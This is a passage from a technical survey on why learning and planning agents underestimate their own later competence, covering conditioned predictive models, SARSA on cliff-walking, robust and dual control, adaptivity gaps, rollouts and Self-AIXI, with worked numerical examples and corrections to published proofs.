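Douglas and colleagues prove that a predictive model conditioned on winning converges to optimal play when it is repeatedly retrained on its own games. The proof covers games of fixed length that have finitely many situations and actions and end in a win or a loss. It also requires that the original players took each available action at least some of the time, because conditioning multiplies an action's previous probability, so a probability of zero stays at zero.

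The proof begins with games of a single move. Each round multiplies an action's chance by its probability of winning, so after k rounds the chances are in these proportions:

πₖ(a) ∝ π₀(a) × p(win | a)ᵏ

If an action wins half as often as the best one, its probability relative to the best action's halves each round and so shrinks to zero. In a longer game, the moves after the first form a shorter game, to which this result already applies. Once play in the shorter game has settled, each first move has a fixed chance of winning, so the single-move argument applies to the first move too.

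The published proof has flaws, although its main conclusion still appears to hold. The main text states that D_KL(π* ‖ πₖ) goes to zero, where π* is the optimal policy, but the appendix reverses the order to D_KL(πₖ ‖ π*). Only the main text's version is right in the card game. The optimal policy never opens with a heart, while every agent in the sequence sometimes does, so the appendix's divergence is infinite in every round. The main text's divergence for the opening move is ln(5/4), or about 0.22, for Agent 4, and it falls towards zero for later agents. Karwowski and Douglas restate the theorem with the appendix's order.

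The appendix's claim that the agent keeps the original players' preference between two opening moves that end up equally good is also false. Suppose the heart opening always won. Random players would then win every game after a heart and a quarter of their games after a diamond, so Agent 1 would open with a diamond only a fifth of the time. From then on both openings would always win, so the chance of opening with a diamond would stay at a fifth, a permanent but harmless bias caused by the early underestimate.

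A more serious flaw is that the proof compares fixed sequences of actions, which works only if the agent never needs to react to chance events. Suppose one opening leads to a coin toss, where the agent sees the result and must name it to win, while the other opening wins 60% of the time whatever the agent does next. Any fixed sequence that begins with the coin toss wins half the time, so the proof implies that the agents will settle on the other opening. But a conditioned agent sees how the coin landed and always names the result correctly. Its chance of choosing the coin toss rises from 45% for Agent 1 to 58% for Agent 2 and 70% for Agent 3, and it approaches 100% for later agents. The agents therefore converge on the best policy, which is different from the one the proof describes. Applying the single-move argument separately to each situation, working backwards from the last move, repairs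 the proof.

Earlier work on a closely related algorithm supports the same conclusion. In reward-weighted regression, a program acts for a while and then learns to imitate its own actions, weighting each one by the total reward that followed. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) shows that this produces exactly the update C(π) and proves that it converges to an optimal policy, even when actions have random results. The proof requires every reward to be greater than zero and later rewards to count for less than earlier ones. The card game meets neither requirement, and the paper discusses such cases without proving convergence for them. Adding a constant to every reward can make them all positive, but it slows learning. If a win in the card game counted as 2 and a loss as 1, the odds of a diamond would rise by a third each round instead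 of doubling, even after the agent had learned to complete the sequence.

Štrupl and colleagues also show that if an agent changes only its next choice and then continues as before, its value rises by the variance of Q across its possible actions, divided by V. For the first card, that is 0.0156/0.375, which raises the random players' win rate only from 0.375 to 0.417. The rest of Agent 1's improvement, to 0.667, comes from playing the later cards better, which Agent 1 doesn't take into account when it chooses its opening.

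Karwowski and Douglas prove that no round of conditioning lowers the chance of success, even in a random world, so the policy improvement theorem's guarantee holds for these agents too. They acknowledge that they otherwise have only negative results for random environments. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers related methods that condition on a chosen goal or return. It shows that their policies and success rates vary continuously as a perfectly predictable world becomes random, so a very small amount of randomness changes them only slightly.

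### The tic-tac-toe experiment

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on tic-tac-toe. They used a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with 2.68 million parameters. They trained it on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on winning, and had it play against an opponent that moved at random. They then recorded 10,000 of the agent's games, trained the model further on them, and repeated the process. They scored a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and averaged the results over four runs.

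| Agent | Score moving first | Score moving second | Divergence moving first | Divergence moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned on winning | 0.7125 | 0.6150 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one retraining | 0.8225 | 0.6775 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two retrainings | 0.8325 | 0.6825 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the first retraining. The second retraining produced gains of 0.01 and 0.005, which could be due to chance because each score is based on about 2,000 games per run. The agent also got better at moving second, even though it always moved first in the games used for retraining.

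The experiment does not establish why the scores rose. Retraining might have corrected the model's forecast of its own later moves, as the theory predicts, but it also gave the model more examples of good play. When the same model moved first without conditioning, its score rose from 0.5725 to 0.7675 over the two retrainings. A clearer test would be to find positions where a certain move is right only for a player who follows it up well, and check whether the agent starts to choose that move.

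The last two columns show how much conditioning on victory changes the model's behaviour. This divergence fell after the first retraining and rose after the second, ending higher than it began for games in which the agent moved first. Douglas and colleagues had warned that their theory guarantees less incoherence only in the limit of many retrainings, so the rise does not contradict the theorem, but it does make the divergence a poor measure of progress over two rounds.

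Karwowski and Douglas later redefined incoherence to separate it more clearly from poor play. In its simplest form, the new measure compares an agent with one that chooses each action in proportion to how likely it is to succeed after taking it. In the card game, this comparison agent would open with a diamond two thirds of the time, because it would always win after a diamond and win half the time after a heart. By this measure, incoherence falls from 0.23 for Agent 1 to 0.06 for Agent 2 and zero for Agent 3, then rises to 0.04 for Agent 4. Agent 4 opens with a diamond more than two thirds of the time and wins more games than Agent 3 as a result, so a coherent agent is not always the best one.

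They found the same fall and rise when they held this standard of comparison fixed and repeatedly conditioned agents on small, randomly generated decision problems. Over the first four rounds, though, lower incoherence correlated with higher reward, at an average of 0.98 across 140 problems.

Karwowski and Douglas also examined whether incoherence helps explain which problems are hard to learn. Laidlaw and colleagues had found that deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error, tends to succeed when the action that is best if random play follows is also best if perfect play follows. In Karwowski and Douglas's problems, incoherence had a correlation of 0.40 with how often these two actions differed and 0.24 with an estimate of how hard the problem was. Both relationships are real but modest, and the largest problem had only 122 situations.

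### When a predictor makes an agent too sure of the facts

Agents made from predictive models can also be overconfident. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. An agent built from the model doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because the box the expert opened always held one, although its real chance is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this an *auto-suggestive delusion*, in which the agent treats its own action as evidence about a fact it never observed.

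The delusion about the world and predictor-policy incoherence, which concerns the agent's later behaviour, both arise because the model treats the agent's actions as if somebody else had taken them. The agent is overconfident in the box game because that other person knew more than it does, and too cautious in the card game because that person played worse than it does. The same agent could make both mistakes, for instance by assuming that it has a chess expert's secret preparation while expecting to play the endgame like a beginner.

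Ortega and colleagues treat the agent's own actions as *interventions*, changes made from outside that reveal nothing about their hidden causes. In the box game, the agent then correctly predicts a prize half the time. This does not fix predictor-policy incoherence. If all the players in the card game's data play randomly, the diamond opening is still rated 1/4. If 10% are experts, its rating falls from 0.39 to 0.325, because the model can no longer treat the diamond as evidence that the player is an expert. The agent needs a forecast of its own play, but ignoring the evidence in its first move leaves it with a forecast of the average player's.

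Retraining can also reduce the delusion, because the agent's own attempts include cases where its guesses were wrong. Douglas and colleagues trained a small model to open a padlock with 15 two-way switches. Ten of the correct settings were always the same and five varied, but the experts in the training data knew all 15. The trained model therefore tended to predict that the lock would open once it had flipped the last switches. Further training on its own attempts cut the measure of delusion from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still had no way to determine the five varying settings.

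### Evidence from larger models

Nobody appears to have tested predictor-policy incoherence directly on a full-scale language model. Douglas and colleagues proposed this as a next step in 2024, but Karwowski and Douglas still experimented only on small problems they could solve exactly. Several other experiments are relevant to parts of the theory.

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes language models that learned chess from game records and formed an internal estimate of the players' skill. When a game started from a position reached by 20 random moves, adding a "skill vector" to the model's internal activity raised its win rate against a weak chess program by up to 2.6 times. The same change helped only slightly from the normal starting position. This fits the idea that the model inferred from the random moves that the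 players were weak, and so predicted weak moves.

Maia-2, a chess model that predicts human moves at a given rating, also has chess ability that it doesn't use when it imitates weak players. In *Playing Dumb* (2026), an intervention on the model raised the share of positions where it found the best move from 14.4% to 82.8% at the lowest ratings.

General language models show a similar effect outside games. Sinha and colleagues inserted false answers into a model's record in their running-total task and confirmed that earlier errors cause later ones. Larger models were just as susceptible. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text continues an error-filled record with more errors.

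In all three experiments, the models actually played or calculated worse, so a model that expected this would have been right and would not have underestimated itself. Predictor-policy incoherence requires the agent's later play to be better than the forecast behind its present choice. The experiments therefore support the claim that a model infers who is acting from earlier moves, but not the claim that it underestimates itself as a result.

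Later training may weaken the mistake by teaching a model to recognise its own output. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) compared *base models*, which have learned only to predict text, with *post-trained models*, which developers have trained further to act as assistants. They measured how uncertain each model was about the next word when reading its own answers and other models' answers. Post-trained models were more certain when reading their own answers, but base models showed almost no difference. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

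G. and Lindsey used OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model with published versions from each stage of training, to find when the model began to recognise its own text. The ability first appeared when developers trained the model to imitate example answers, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between answers extended it to other text, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers strengthened it. The first two of these stages did not use the model's own current output, so a model can learn to recognise its own text without the kind of retraining that Douglas and colleagues studied. A model that recognises its own text may still be unable to forecast its own success, and G. and Lindsey did not test whether it can.

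Douglas and colleagues expect reinforcement learning from human feedback and similar methods to reduce incoherence, because these methods train models on their own outputs. They also suggest that developers might sometimes keep the limitation on purpose. To test the underlying theory directly, Karwowski and Douglas propose training a model on a game such as chess, controlling which players are in the data, and calculating which move is best if those players finish the game and which is best if the agent does.

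## Which planning and learning methods make the same mistake?

Several standard methods in reinforcement learning and control theory (the study of how to steer a system towards a target) can make an agent underestimate itself even if it never learns from anyone else's behaviour. Depending on the method, the equations assume that the agent will later make random slips, follow a fixed script, learn nothing new or play an old strategy, when it will actually do better.

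### Learning values while making random moves

A learning agent usually makes some random moves, because it can't find out what an action does without trying it. This is a form of *exploration*, which means taking actions that look worse than the best known one in order to learn. If the agent estimates values as if it will keep making random moves, it will avoid places where a wrong move would lose a lot of reward, even after it has stopped making them.

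The standard illustration is the cliff-walking task from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook. An agent walks across a grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the rest of the bottom row is a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for a fall, which also sends it back to the start. The version in *Numerical Computing with Python* has 4 rows and 12 columns, and its agent moves at random 10% of the time. The shortest safe path runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps, while a path along the top row takes 17.

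Two learning methods, SARSA and Q-learning, settle on different paths. After each step, both move their estimate of the last action's value towards a target:

SARSA: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

In SARSA's target, a′ is the action the agent takes next, which is sometimes a random one. *Temporal Difference Learning* explains that this lowers the value of squares near the cliff. Q-learning's target always uses the best next action, so the random moves don't affect it. In *A Cliffhanger*, SARSA learns the path along the top row and Q-learning learns the path along the edge.

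SARSA is right to prefer the top row while the agent still makes random moves. A random move goes in one of four directions, so on each square beside the cliff the agent has a 0.1 × 1/4 = 2.5% chance of stepping off. The edge path crosses ten such squares. Including falls, the agent loses about 50 points on an average trip along the edge and a little over 20 along the top row. Once the random moves stop, it loses 13 points along the edge and 17 along the top row. An agent that keeps using its SARSA values then loses 4 more points per trip than it needs to, because those values still assume that it will sometimes move at random.

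SARSA and Q-learning can produce very different values. A UBC lecture (2021) compares them on a smaller grid, with a SARSA agent that takes its best known action 80% of the time. The estimated value of the starting square is 6.8 points under SARSA and 19.1 under Q-learning. The lower figure is a fair estimate for an agent that will keep making random moves, but too low for one that is about to stop making them.

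The usual remedy is to reduce the random moves gradually. SARSA's assumed continuation then approaches the agent's best play, and both methods learn the edge path. The reduction has to be slow enough for the agent to keep visiting the edge. Otherwise it stays on the top row and never gets the experience that would raise its estimates for the edge. Q-learning avoids the problem from the beginning, but its agent keeps falling off the cliff during training, which matters more for a physical machine than for a simulation. *On-Policy Learning* gives the example of a robot near the top of a flight of stairs, where the best route may be dangerous while it is still exploring.

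### Training against a hostile later self

Some designers deliberately make the agent assume a less competent later self. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) describes two ways to train agents to cope with actions that don't come out as intended, such as when something pushes a robot. In the first, an adversary takes control with probability α at each step and performs the worst possible action. In the second, the adversary only distorts the agent's action. If the agent chooses a and the adversary chooses ā, the robot performs (1 − α)a + αā.

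In the first version, the value of a situation under the best policy follows the formula from Zorowitz and colleagues' model of anxiety, with w = 1 − α. This formula mixes the values of the best and worst available actions.

Assuming an adversary is harsher than assuming random slips. At the edge of the cliff, a random move leads over it a quarter of the time, while an adversary's move always does. With α = 0.1, the chance of passing the ten edge squares without a fall is about 78% with random moves and 35% with an adversary. An agent that trains against an adversary and then acts without interference will stay further from danger than would be justified even if it still made SARSA's random moves.

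*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) describes the assumption as a set of policies around the intended one. The intended policy is valued at the reward the agent would earn by following the worst policy in the set. If the agent's real behaviour lies in the set, this estimate can't be too high, and it is exact only if the real behaviour is as bad as the worst case. The obvious correction is to set α to the agent's actual error rate and replace the adversary with a realistic model of the errors.

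Tessler and colleagues found that, in simulated robot tasks, agents trained with an adversary did better than ordinary ones even when nothing interfered with their actions. Preparing for disturbances can't improve on the best possible policy for an undisturbed robot, so the ordinary training must not have found that policy. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary acts as regularization, a constraint that stops a learner from fitting its training too closely. Pessimism about later actions can therefore improve an agent's skill while making the agent underestimate that skill.

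Planning against this adversary is provably equivalent to planning against the worst of a certain set of models of the world, so an agent that doubts itself can end up with the same policy as one that doubts its surroundings.

### Plans that cannot respond to events

An agent can also underestimate itself by planning as if its later actions were fixed now and could not respond to new information. This is called *open-loop planning*. *Closed-loop* or *feedback* planning chooses a rule for responding instead of a list of actions.

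Suppose an agent has to keep a quantity x between −2 and 2. At each step it adds a correction u, and then a disturbance w, which can be anything from −1 to 1, changes x again:

x′ = x + u + w

The agent starts at x = 0 and wants a guarantee that it will never break the limit. If it fixes its corrections in advance, then after n steps:

xₙ = (sum of the n corrections) + (sum of the n disturbances)

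The first sum is a known number, but the second can be anywhere from −n to n. After two steps, the possible values of x span a range of width 4, which just fits between −2 and 2. After three steps the width is 6, and no choice of corrections can keep the whole range within those limits. The agent concludes that the task is impossible beyond the second step.

The task is easy. If the agent observes x before each step and sets u = −x, the correction cancels whatever has accumulated and leaves x′ = w. The quantity then stays within 1 of zero, however long the task lasts.

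This mistake is common in *model predictive control*, where a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again. Its behaviour is therefore closed-loop even if each plan is open-loop. In the example, a controller that plans two steps ahead finds a safe plan every time and stays within the limit forever, but one that plans three steps ahead finds no safe plan and gives up at the start. Looking further ahead makes the controller more cautious because each extra step adds a disturbance to the plan without any later correction for it.

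In 1998, Pierre Scokaert and David Mayne proposed a remedy now known as feedback min-max control. It looks for the plan with the lowest worst-case cost, but the plan may contain a different later action for each possible sequence of disturbances, as long as no action depends on disturbances that haven't happened yet. In the example, the plan might start with u = 0 and continue with −1 if x has risen to 1, or with +1 if x has fallen to −1. Checking the two extreme disturbances at each step is enough, because the system is linear and any disturbance in between keeps it within the same limits.

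The difficulty is the size of the plan. With two extremes at each step, a ten-step plan contains 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 actions instead of 10. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2004) note in *Feedback min max model predictive control* that solving such problems exactly is generally too demanding for practical use, so engineers rely on approximations.

A simple approximation is to assume that the later self will correct a fixed fraction K of any deviation, so that u = −Kx and x′ = (1 − K)x + w. If x is no further than 1/K from zero, the next value is no further than (1 − K)/K + 1 = 1/K either. With K = 1, this gives the limit of 1 found above. With K = 0.5, it gives exactly 2, which is still safe. So an agent that will really correct all of each deviation can be pessimistic enough to expect to correct only half, and still see that the task is possible and not refuse it.

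### How much can ignoring later responses cost?

For some problems, mathematicians have found a limit on how much a fixed plan can lose. In *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008) compare the best plan that can respond to events with the best plan that can't. The *adaptivity gap* is the largest ratio between the two plans' expected values across all cases of a given type of problem.

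In one scheduling example, an agent has one day and three jobs. Each job earns 1 point if the agent finishes it by the end of the day and nothing otherwise. The agent learns how long a job takes only by doing it.

| Job | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 or 0.6 of a day, equally likely |
| 2 | 0.8 of a day |
| 3 | 0.4 or 0.9 of a day, equally likely |

The best fixed order is 1, 2, 3. Job 1 always fits, and job 2 fits if job 1 took 0.2 of the day, so the plan earns 1.5 points on average. An agent that can choose its next job after seeing how long the last one took also starts with job 1. If that takes 0.2 of the day, it does job 2, which fits exactly. If it takes 0.6, the agent tries job 3, which fits half the time. This agent earns an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 points, or 7/6 as much.

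Now suppose the agent could take 1.6 points for certain instead of working that day. If it values the day at 1.5, the value of its best fixed order, it takes the sure points. If it had worked instead, it would have responded to the first job's length and earned 1.75 on average.

Dean and colleagues prove that the adaptivity gap for this type of problem is at most 4, so if an agent values the day by its best fixed order, the true value is at most four times its estimate. If a sure option is worth more than that, the agent is right to decline the work, however well it would have responded. If the sure option is worth between one and four times the estimate, declining the work could be a mistake.

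Nobody knows exactly how large the gap is. Dean and colleagues found cases where it comes arbitrarily close to 1.25, and Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, found cases where it reaches 1.37. Barak and Talgam-Cohen mainly studied a harsher version in which running over forfeits everything earned so far, as when a drone collects samples and loses them all if its battery runs out. In that version, the gap is at least 2 and at most 8.47. They also found that an agent that may check once how much of its capacity it has used can earn up to 1.69 times as much as one that never checks. An agent could therefore remove part of its underestimate by planning for one well-timed check instead of for every possible course of events.

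These limits depend on the problem. Dean and colleagues assume that an agent can't abandon a job it has started, and they note that their result would fail otherwise. Suppose there are 20 jobs worth 1 point each, and each takes either no time or slightly more than the whole day, with equal chances. An agent that can't abandon a job will finish about 1 on average before it gets stuck, while one that can abandon any job that doesn't finish immediately will finish about 10. With 200 jobs, the second agent would finish about 100, but the estimate that ignores quitting would still be about 1. The control example has no finite limit either, because the fixed plan fails completely and the responsive one always works.

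### Controllers that ignore their own future learning

A controller can respond to everything it observes and still underestimate its future competence if it plans as though it will learn nothing more. In control theory, this assumption makes the controller too cautious to learn.

Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, explain this with a system that has a single quantity x, which the controller wants to bring to zero. In a simplified form, the system is:

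x′ = x + bu + noise

Here u is the control and b is how strongly it acts. The controller estimates b as μ, with variance σ². The noise has mean zero and variance q.

Suppose the controller minimizes the expected square of x′. Averaging over the possible values of b and the noise gives:

E[x′²] = (x + μu)² + σ²u² + q

The middle term is the cost of uncertainty. A stronger control multiplies the controller's ignorance of b, so it makes the result less predictable. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives:

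u = −μx / (μ² + σ²)

If b were known, the controller would use u = −x/b and cancel the deviation completely. When b is uncertain, it applies only the fraction μ²/(μ² + σ²) of the correction based on its best guess. Engineers call this *cautious control*. DTU Compute's *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025) notes that the controller corrects too little even when its best guess is exactly right, unless no uncertainty remains.

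The trouble is that the controller learns about b only by acting. After it applies u and observes the result, its new variance is:

σ²q / (u²σ² + q)

If u is zero, the variance doesn't change. The table shows what happens with x = 1, μ = 1 and q = 1. The last column shows how much the controller would learn if it made the full correction, u = −1.

| Variance now | Cautious control | Variance afterwards | Variance after a full correction |
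|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 9 | −0.10 | 8.26 | 0.90 |
| 99 | −0.01 | 98.03 | 0.99 |

The controllers that most need to learn about b learn the least. A controller with variance 99 could remove almost all its uncertainty in one step, but it acts so weakly that it removes about 1%. This is the *turn-off phenomenon*, the subject of Swedish control engineer Björn Wittenmark's 1971 report *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*.

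The problem is worse when b changes over time. Suppose the drift adds 1 to the variance at every step. Starting from 9, the cautious controller reduces the variance to 8.26, but the drift raises it to 9.26, so the controller acts even more weakly. As long as x stays near 1, the controller never learns as fast as b drifts, so its uncertainty keeps growing and its actions shrink toward zero. DTU Compute's course notes therefore recommend cautious control for systems whose parameters are constant or nearly constant, but not for time-varying systems in general.

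Klenske and Hennig point out that the cautious rule is exactly optimal for the last step of a task, when the agent has no later step in which to use what it learns. The mistake is to use the rule at every step, as if each were the last.

A two-step example shows how the cautious rule can do worse than experimenting. Suppose there is no noise, x is 10, b is either 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each step adds a penalty of x², measured after the step. The expected value of b is zero, so the cautious rule does nothing at both steps, for a total penalty of 100 + 100 = 200. If the controller tried u = 1 first, x would become 11 or 9, for an average penalty of 101. The controller would then know b and could bring x to zero at the second step, so the average total would be 101.

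The cautious rule itself would make that perfect second move, because it acts at full strength once the uncertainty is gone. The controller avoids the experiment only because it assumes it will be as uncertain later as it is now. On that assumption, the experiment would incur a penalty of 101 + 101 = 202 points, slightly more than doing nothing. The underestimation gap is 101 points for the experiment and zero for doing nothing.

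Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, prove an identity for a closely related system that shows why the later self is bolder. The expected value of μ² + σ² stays the same whatever control the agent applies, so an observation that is expected to reduce σ² must be expected to raise μ² by the same amount. In the example, μ² + σ² is 0 + 1 before the experiment and 1 + 0 after it. The cautious rule acts at the fraction μ²/(μ² + σ²) of full strength, so it does nothing before the experiment and corrects the whole deviation afterward.

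The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described the general solution in 1960 and 1961. In *dual control*, the agent treats its own knowledge as part of the situation that its actions change. Each action then affects both the system and what the agent will know later. Klenske and Hennig computed the result for a two-step version of their noisy system. The expected cost was lowest a small distance to either side of u = 0, so the best first move was a modest experiment in either direction.

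Exact dual control is rarely practical. Even in the two-step problem, Klenske and Hennig had to estimate the expected cost by random sampling because it has no closed-form expression. Wang and colleagues proved that standard planning algorithms converge to an optimal policy for their system, but only after replacing its continuous noise with noise that takes a countable set of values. They don't show how closely the modified system matches the original.

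Engineers therefore often reward learning directly. *Adaptive dual control* (2002) recommends adding a term to the controller's cost that reflects how good its estimates will be after the action. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) similarly adds exploration bonuses for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and the calculation stays about as simple as before. A bonus makes the agent act as if it expected to benefit from what it learns, though the agent doesn't forecast how. If the bonus is too small, the controller still turns off, and if it is too large, the controller disturbs the system to gain knowledge it doesn't need.

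### Looking ahead with a weak or outdated continuation

Many planners look a few steps ahead and then use a simple policy to estimate what happens after that. In a *rollout*, the planner tries each action in simulation, lets the simple policy finish the task, and takes the action with the best average result. The simple policy may be random play, a rule of thumb or an earlier version of the agent. This policy serves as the agent's self-model, but the agent won't follow it, because the agent will plan again at the next step.

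Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent must pick the right one of two options at each. Success is worth 1, and any wrong choice ruins the task. The agent can take a sure 0.2 instead, but only before it starts. If it looks one step ahead and assumes it will choose randomly afterwards, it values the task at (1/2)⁹, or 1/512, and takes the sure option. If someone made it start, it would succeed every time, because at each step the right option has some chance of success and the wrong one has none. This is an extreme case of the policy improvement theorem, with an underestimation gap of 511/512.

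The agent can correct the estimate by looking further ahead or by assuming a better continuation. If it assumes random choices after the lookahead, it must examine eight steps before it values the task above 0.2, since the chance of getting the two remaining choices right is (1/2)² = 0.25. If it assumes a policy that chooses correctly 80% of the time, three steps are enough, since the chance of getting the remaining seven right is 0.8⁷, or about 0.21. This reduces the number of possible sequences of choices in the lookahead from 256 to 8. A moderately good self-model can therefore save a lot of computation, though it still predicts failure about four times out of five for an agent that never fails.

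The perfect record depends on exact values, but real rollouts estimate values from a limited number of simulations. If the agent simulates the right first option 100 times with random choices afterwards, it has only about an 18% chance of seeing even one success. Otherwise both options look worthless and it has to guess. A weak continuation can therefore hide the difference between good and bad actions as well as lower the agent's estimate of itself. The agent then performs badly, which makes its pessimism partly correct.

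A continuation can also be too weak because it is out of date. Suppose an agent's success rate rises by 0.1 percentage points with each attempt, and it predicts its next result from the average of its last 200 attempts. That average reflects the agent's success rate about 100 attempts ago, so the prediction is about 10 points too low. The error disappears after the agent stops improving. Averaging fewer attempts reduces the error but makes the estimate noisier.

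In *Dual policy as self-model for planning*, Yoo, de la Torre and Yang (2023) compared two self-models for an agent that has to reach a goal in a simulated world without being caught by a predator. One agent planned with its current policy as the self-model. The other used a separate network trained to predict the agent's past actions, a process called distillation. The two agents succeeded about equally often (86% and 87%), even though a model of past actions could lag behind an improving agent and make it too cautious. In a world twice as wide as the smallest one tested, the agent with the distilled self-model reached the goal 87% of the time and the other only 56%, a difference that Yoo and colleagues attribute to better exploration.

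They then added a reflex that took over whenever the predator came close. The current policy did not include the reflex, but the distilled model could learn it from the agent's past behaviour. When the reflex was harmful and made the agent freeze, the agent with the distilled model succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 72% for the other agent. We would expect this difference if the other agent was overestimating its ability to escape.

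The more relevant case for underestimation is a helpful reflex that made the agent flee. An agent that plans without knowing about the reflex should expect to be caught more often than it will be, and so stay too far from the predator. Yet the agent with the distilled model succeeded 93% of the time, against 98% for the agent without it. Yoo and colleagues didn't record what either agent expected, so the agent that didn't know about the reflex may not have been pessimistic, or its pessimism may have done little harm because the reflex made the task so easy.

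## Can an agent that learns to predict itself stay too pessimistic forever?

An agent that declines a task never finds out how well it would have done. The software agent from the opening example expects to complete 30% of its rewrites, so it applies the workaround instead, which gives it no evidence about rewriting. It can therefore keep underestimating its success rate at rewrites for as long as it runs.

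The belief behind the mistake may be quite weak. Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that it succeeds at 20% of rewrites and a 20% chance that it succeeds at 70%, which averages to 30%. This is below the break-even chance of 40%, so it never attempts a rewrite. Its true rate is 70%, so a first attempt would probably succeed. That single success would raise its estimate to 43%, so it would start another rewrite.

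An agent that plans for what it might learn could escape this pessimism. It expects a trial rewrite to earn 3 points on average, instead of the 4 it would otherwise get. But it also sees a 20% chance that it is the better kind of rewriter, and discovering this would earn it 3 extra points on every later job. With many jobs ahead, that possible gain justifies a few trials. An agent that plans as if it will learn nothing more, like the cautious controllers described earlier, doesn't count this benefit.

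Experience also corrects overconfidence more reliably than underconfidence, because an agent that underestimates itself may stop making the attempts that would reveal its error. For example, an agent might start with a record of one success and one failure and attempt rewrites for as long as its recorded success rate is at least 40%. If its true rate is 20%, it will keep trying until its recorded rate falls below 40%, and then stop. If its true rate is 70%, it still has about a 34% chance of stopping forever, usually because its first attempt fails.

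### AIXI and Self-AIXI

Theorists have asked whether an ideal learner could stay too pessimistic about itself forever. Their standard model of such a learner is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts with every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It updates the weights after each observation, then chooses its action by planning over the whole future. No computer could run it, so it serves only as a benchmark. AIXI needs no self-model because it works out its later actions instead of predicting them.

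Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), proposed a variant called Self-AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of planning them. It holds two sets of hypotheses, one about the world and one about its own policy. Write b for the believed world and m for the self-model, which is a weighted average of many possible policies. Self-AIXI always takes the action with the highest Q(s, a; m, b). After each action, it multiplies the weight of every candidate policy π by

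π(a | s) / m(a | s)

so policies that predicted the action well gain weight.

This should work because, by the policy improvement theorem, the agent's choices are at least as good as its self-model predicted, and the self-model then learns from those choices, much as in policy iteration. In experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two others.

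Unlike policy iteration, however, which covers every situation in each round, Self-AIXI gets data only from situations it actually reaches.

### The gap in the original proof

Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's. Their proof first shows that the self-model becomes accurate along the path the agent actually takes, so the agent can no longer gain much there by changing a single action. The next step, showing that the whole policy is nearly optimal, requires an extra assumption.

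The assumption concerns the self-model's shortfall from the best achievable value, measured separately in each situation. On average, the shortfall after whichever action makes it largest must be at most 1 + α times the shortfall after the action the agent takes, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ. With γ = 0.9, it can be at most about 11% larger. In effect, the self-model can't be much worse in situations the agent avoids than in those it visits. Catt and colleagues called this being "sensible off-policy" and conjectured that it holds for Self-AIXI except in some exotic cases.

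*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* identifies two gaps in this argument. First, the proof requires the agent's real policy to be among the candidates in its self-model, but Catt and colleagues didn't construct a set of candidates that includes it. This is difficult because the policy depends on the self-model, which must itself contain the policy. The paper fills this gap with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. Second, nobody had shown the off-policy assumption to hold for any combination of policies and environments, and the paper leaves this gap open.

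### An agent trapped by its own forecast

Meulemans and colleagues showed that the off-policy assumption can fail and that Self-AIXI can then stay pessimistic forever. Their proof covers any agent that plans a fixed number of steps, k, and relies on its self-model for the steps after that. Self-AIXI is the case k = 1. For every k, they construct an environment and initial beliefs that keep the agent permanently pessimistic.

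The environment has two actions, "up" and "down". Each up gives a reward of R until the agent first plays down, after which up always gives 0. The first k downs in a row give 0, and every further down in the same run gives 1. Playing up breaks the run, so the count of downs starts again from zero.

In this example, k = 3, γ = 0.9 and R = 0.7, and we scale all values so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1.

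| Course of action | Rewards | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Always up | 0.7 at every step | 0.700 |
| Always down | 0, 0, 0, then 1 at every step | 0.729 |
| Down three times, then always up | 0 at every step | 0 |

Always playing down is best because it earns 1 per step from the fourth step onward, while always playing up earns 0.7 per step. Suppose the agent's self-model predicts that it will play up in every situation, whatever it has done before. The agent can plan three actions, but three downs earn nothing, and it expects to return to up immediately afterwards. It therefore assigns a value of 0 to any plan that starts with down, and it plays up. It faces the same comparison at every later step, so it plays up forever.

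The agent's beliefs about the world are almost exactly right, so its pessimism comes from its self-model. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an agent with the same beliefs about the world and unlimited foresight would always play down. They say the trapped agent does not "trust its future self".

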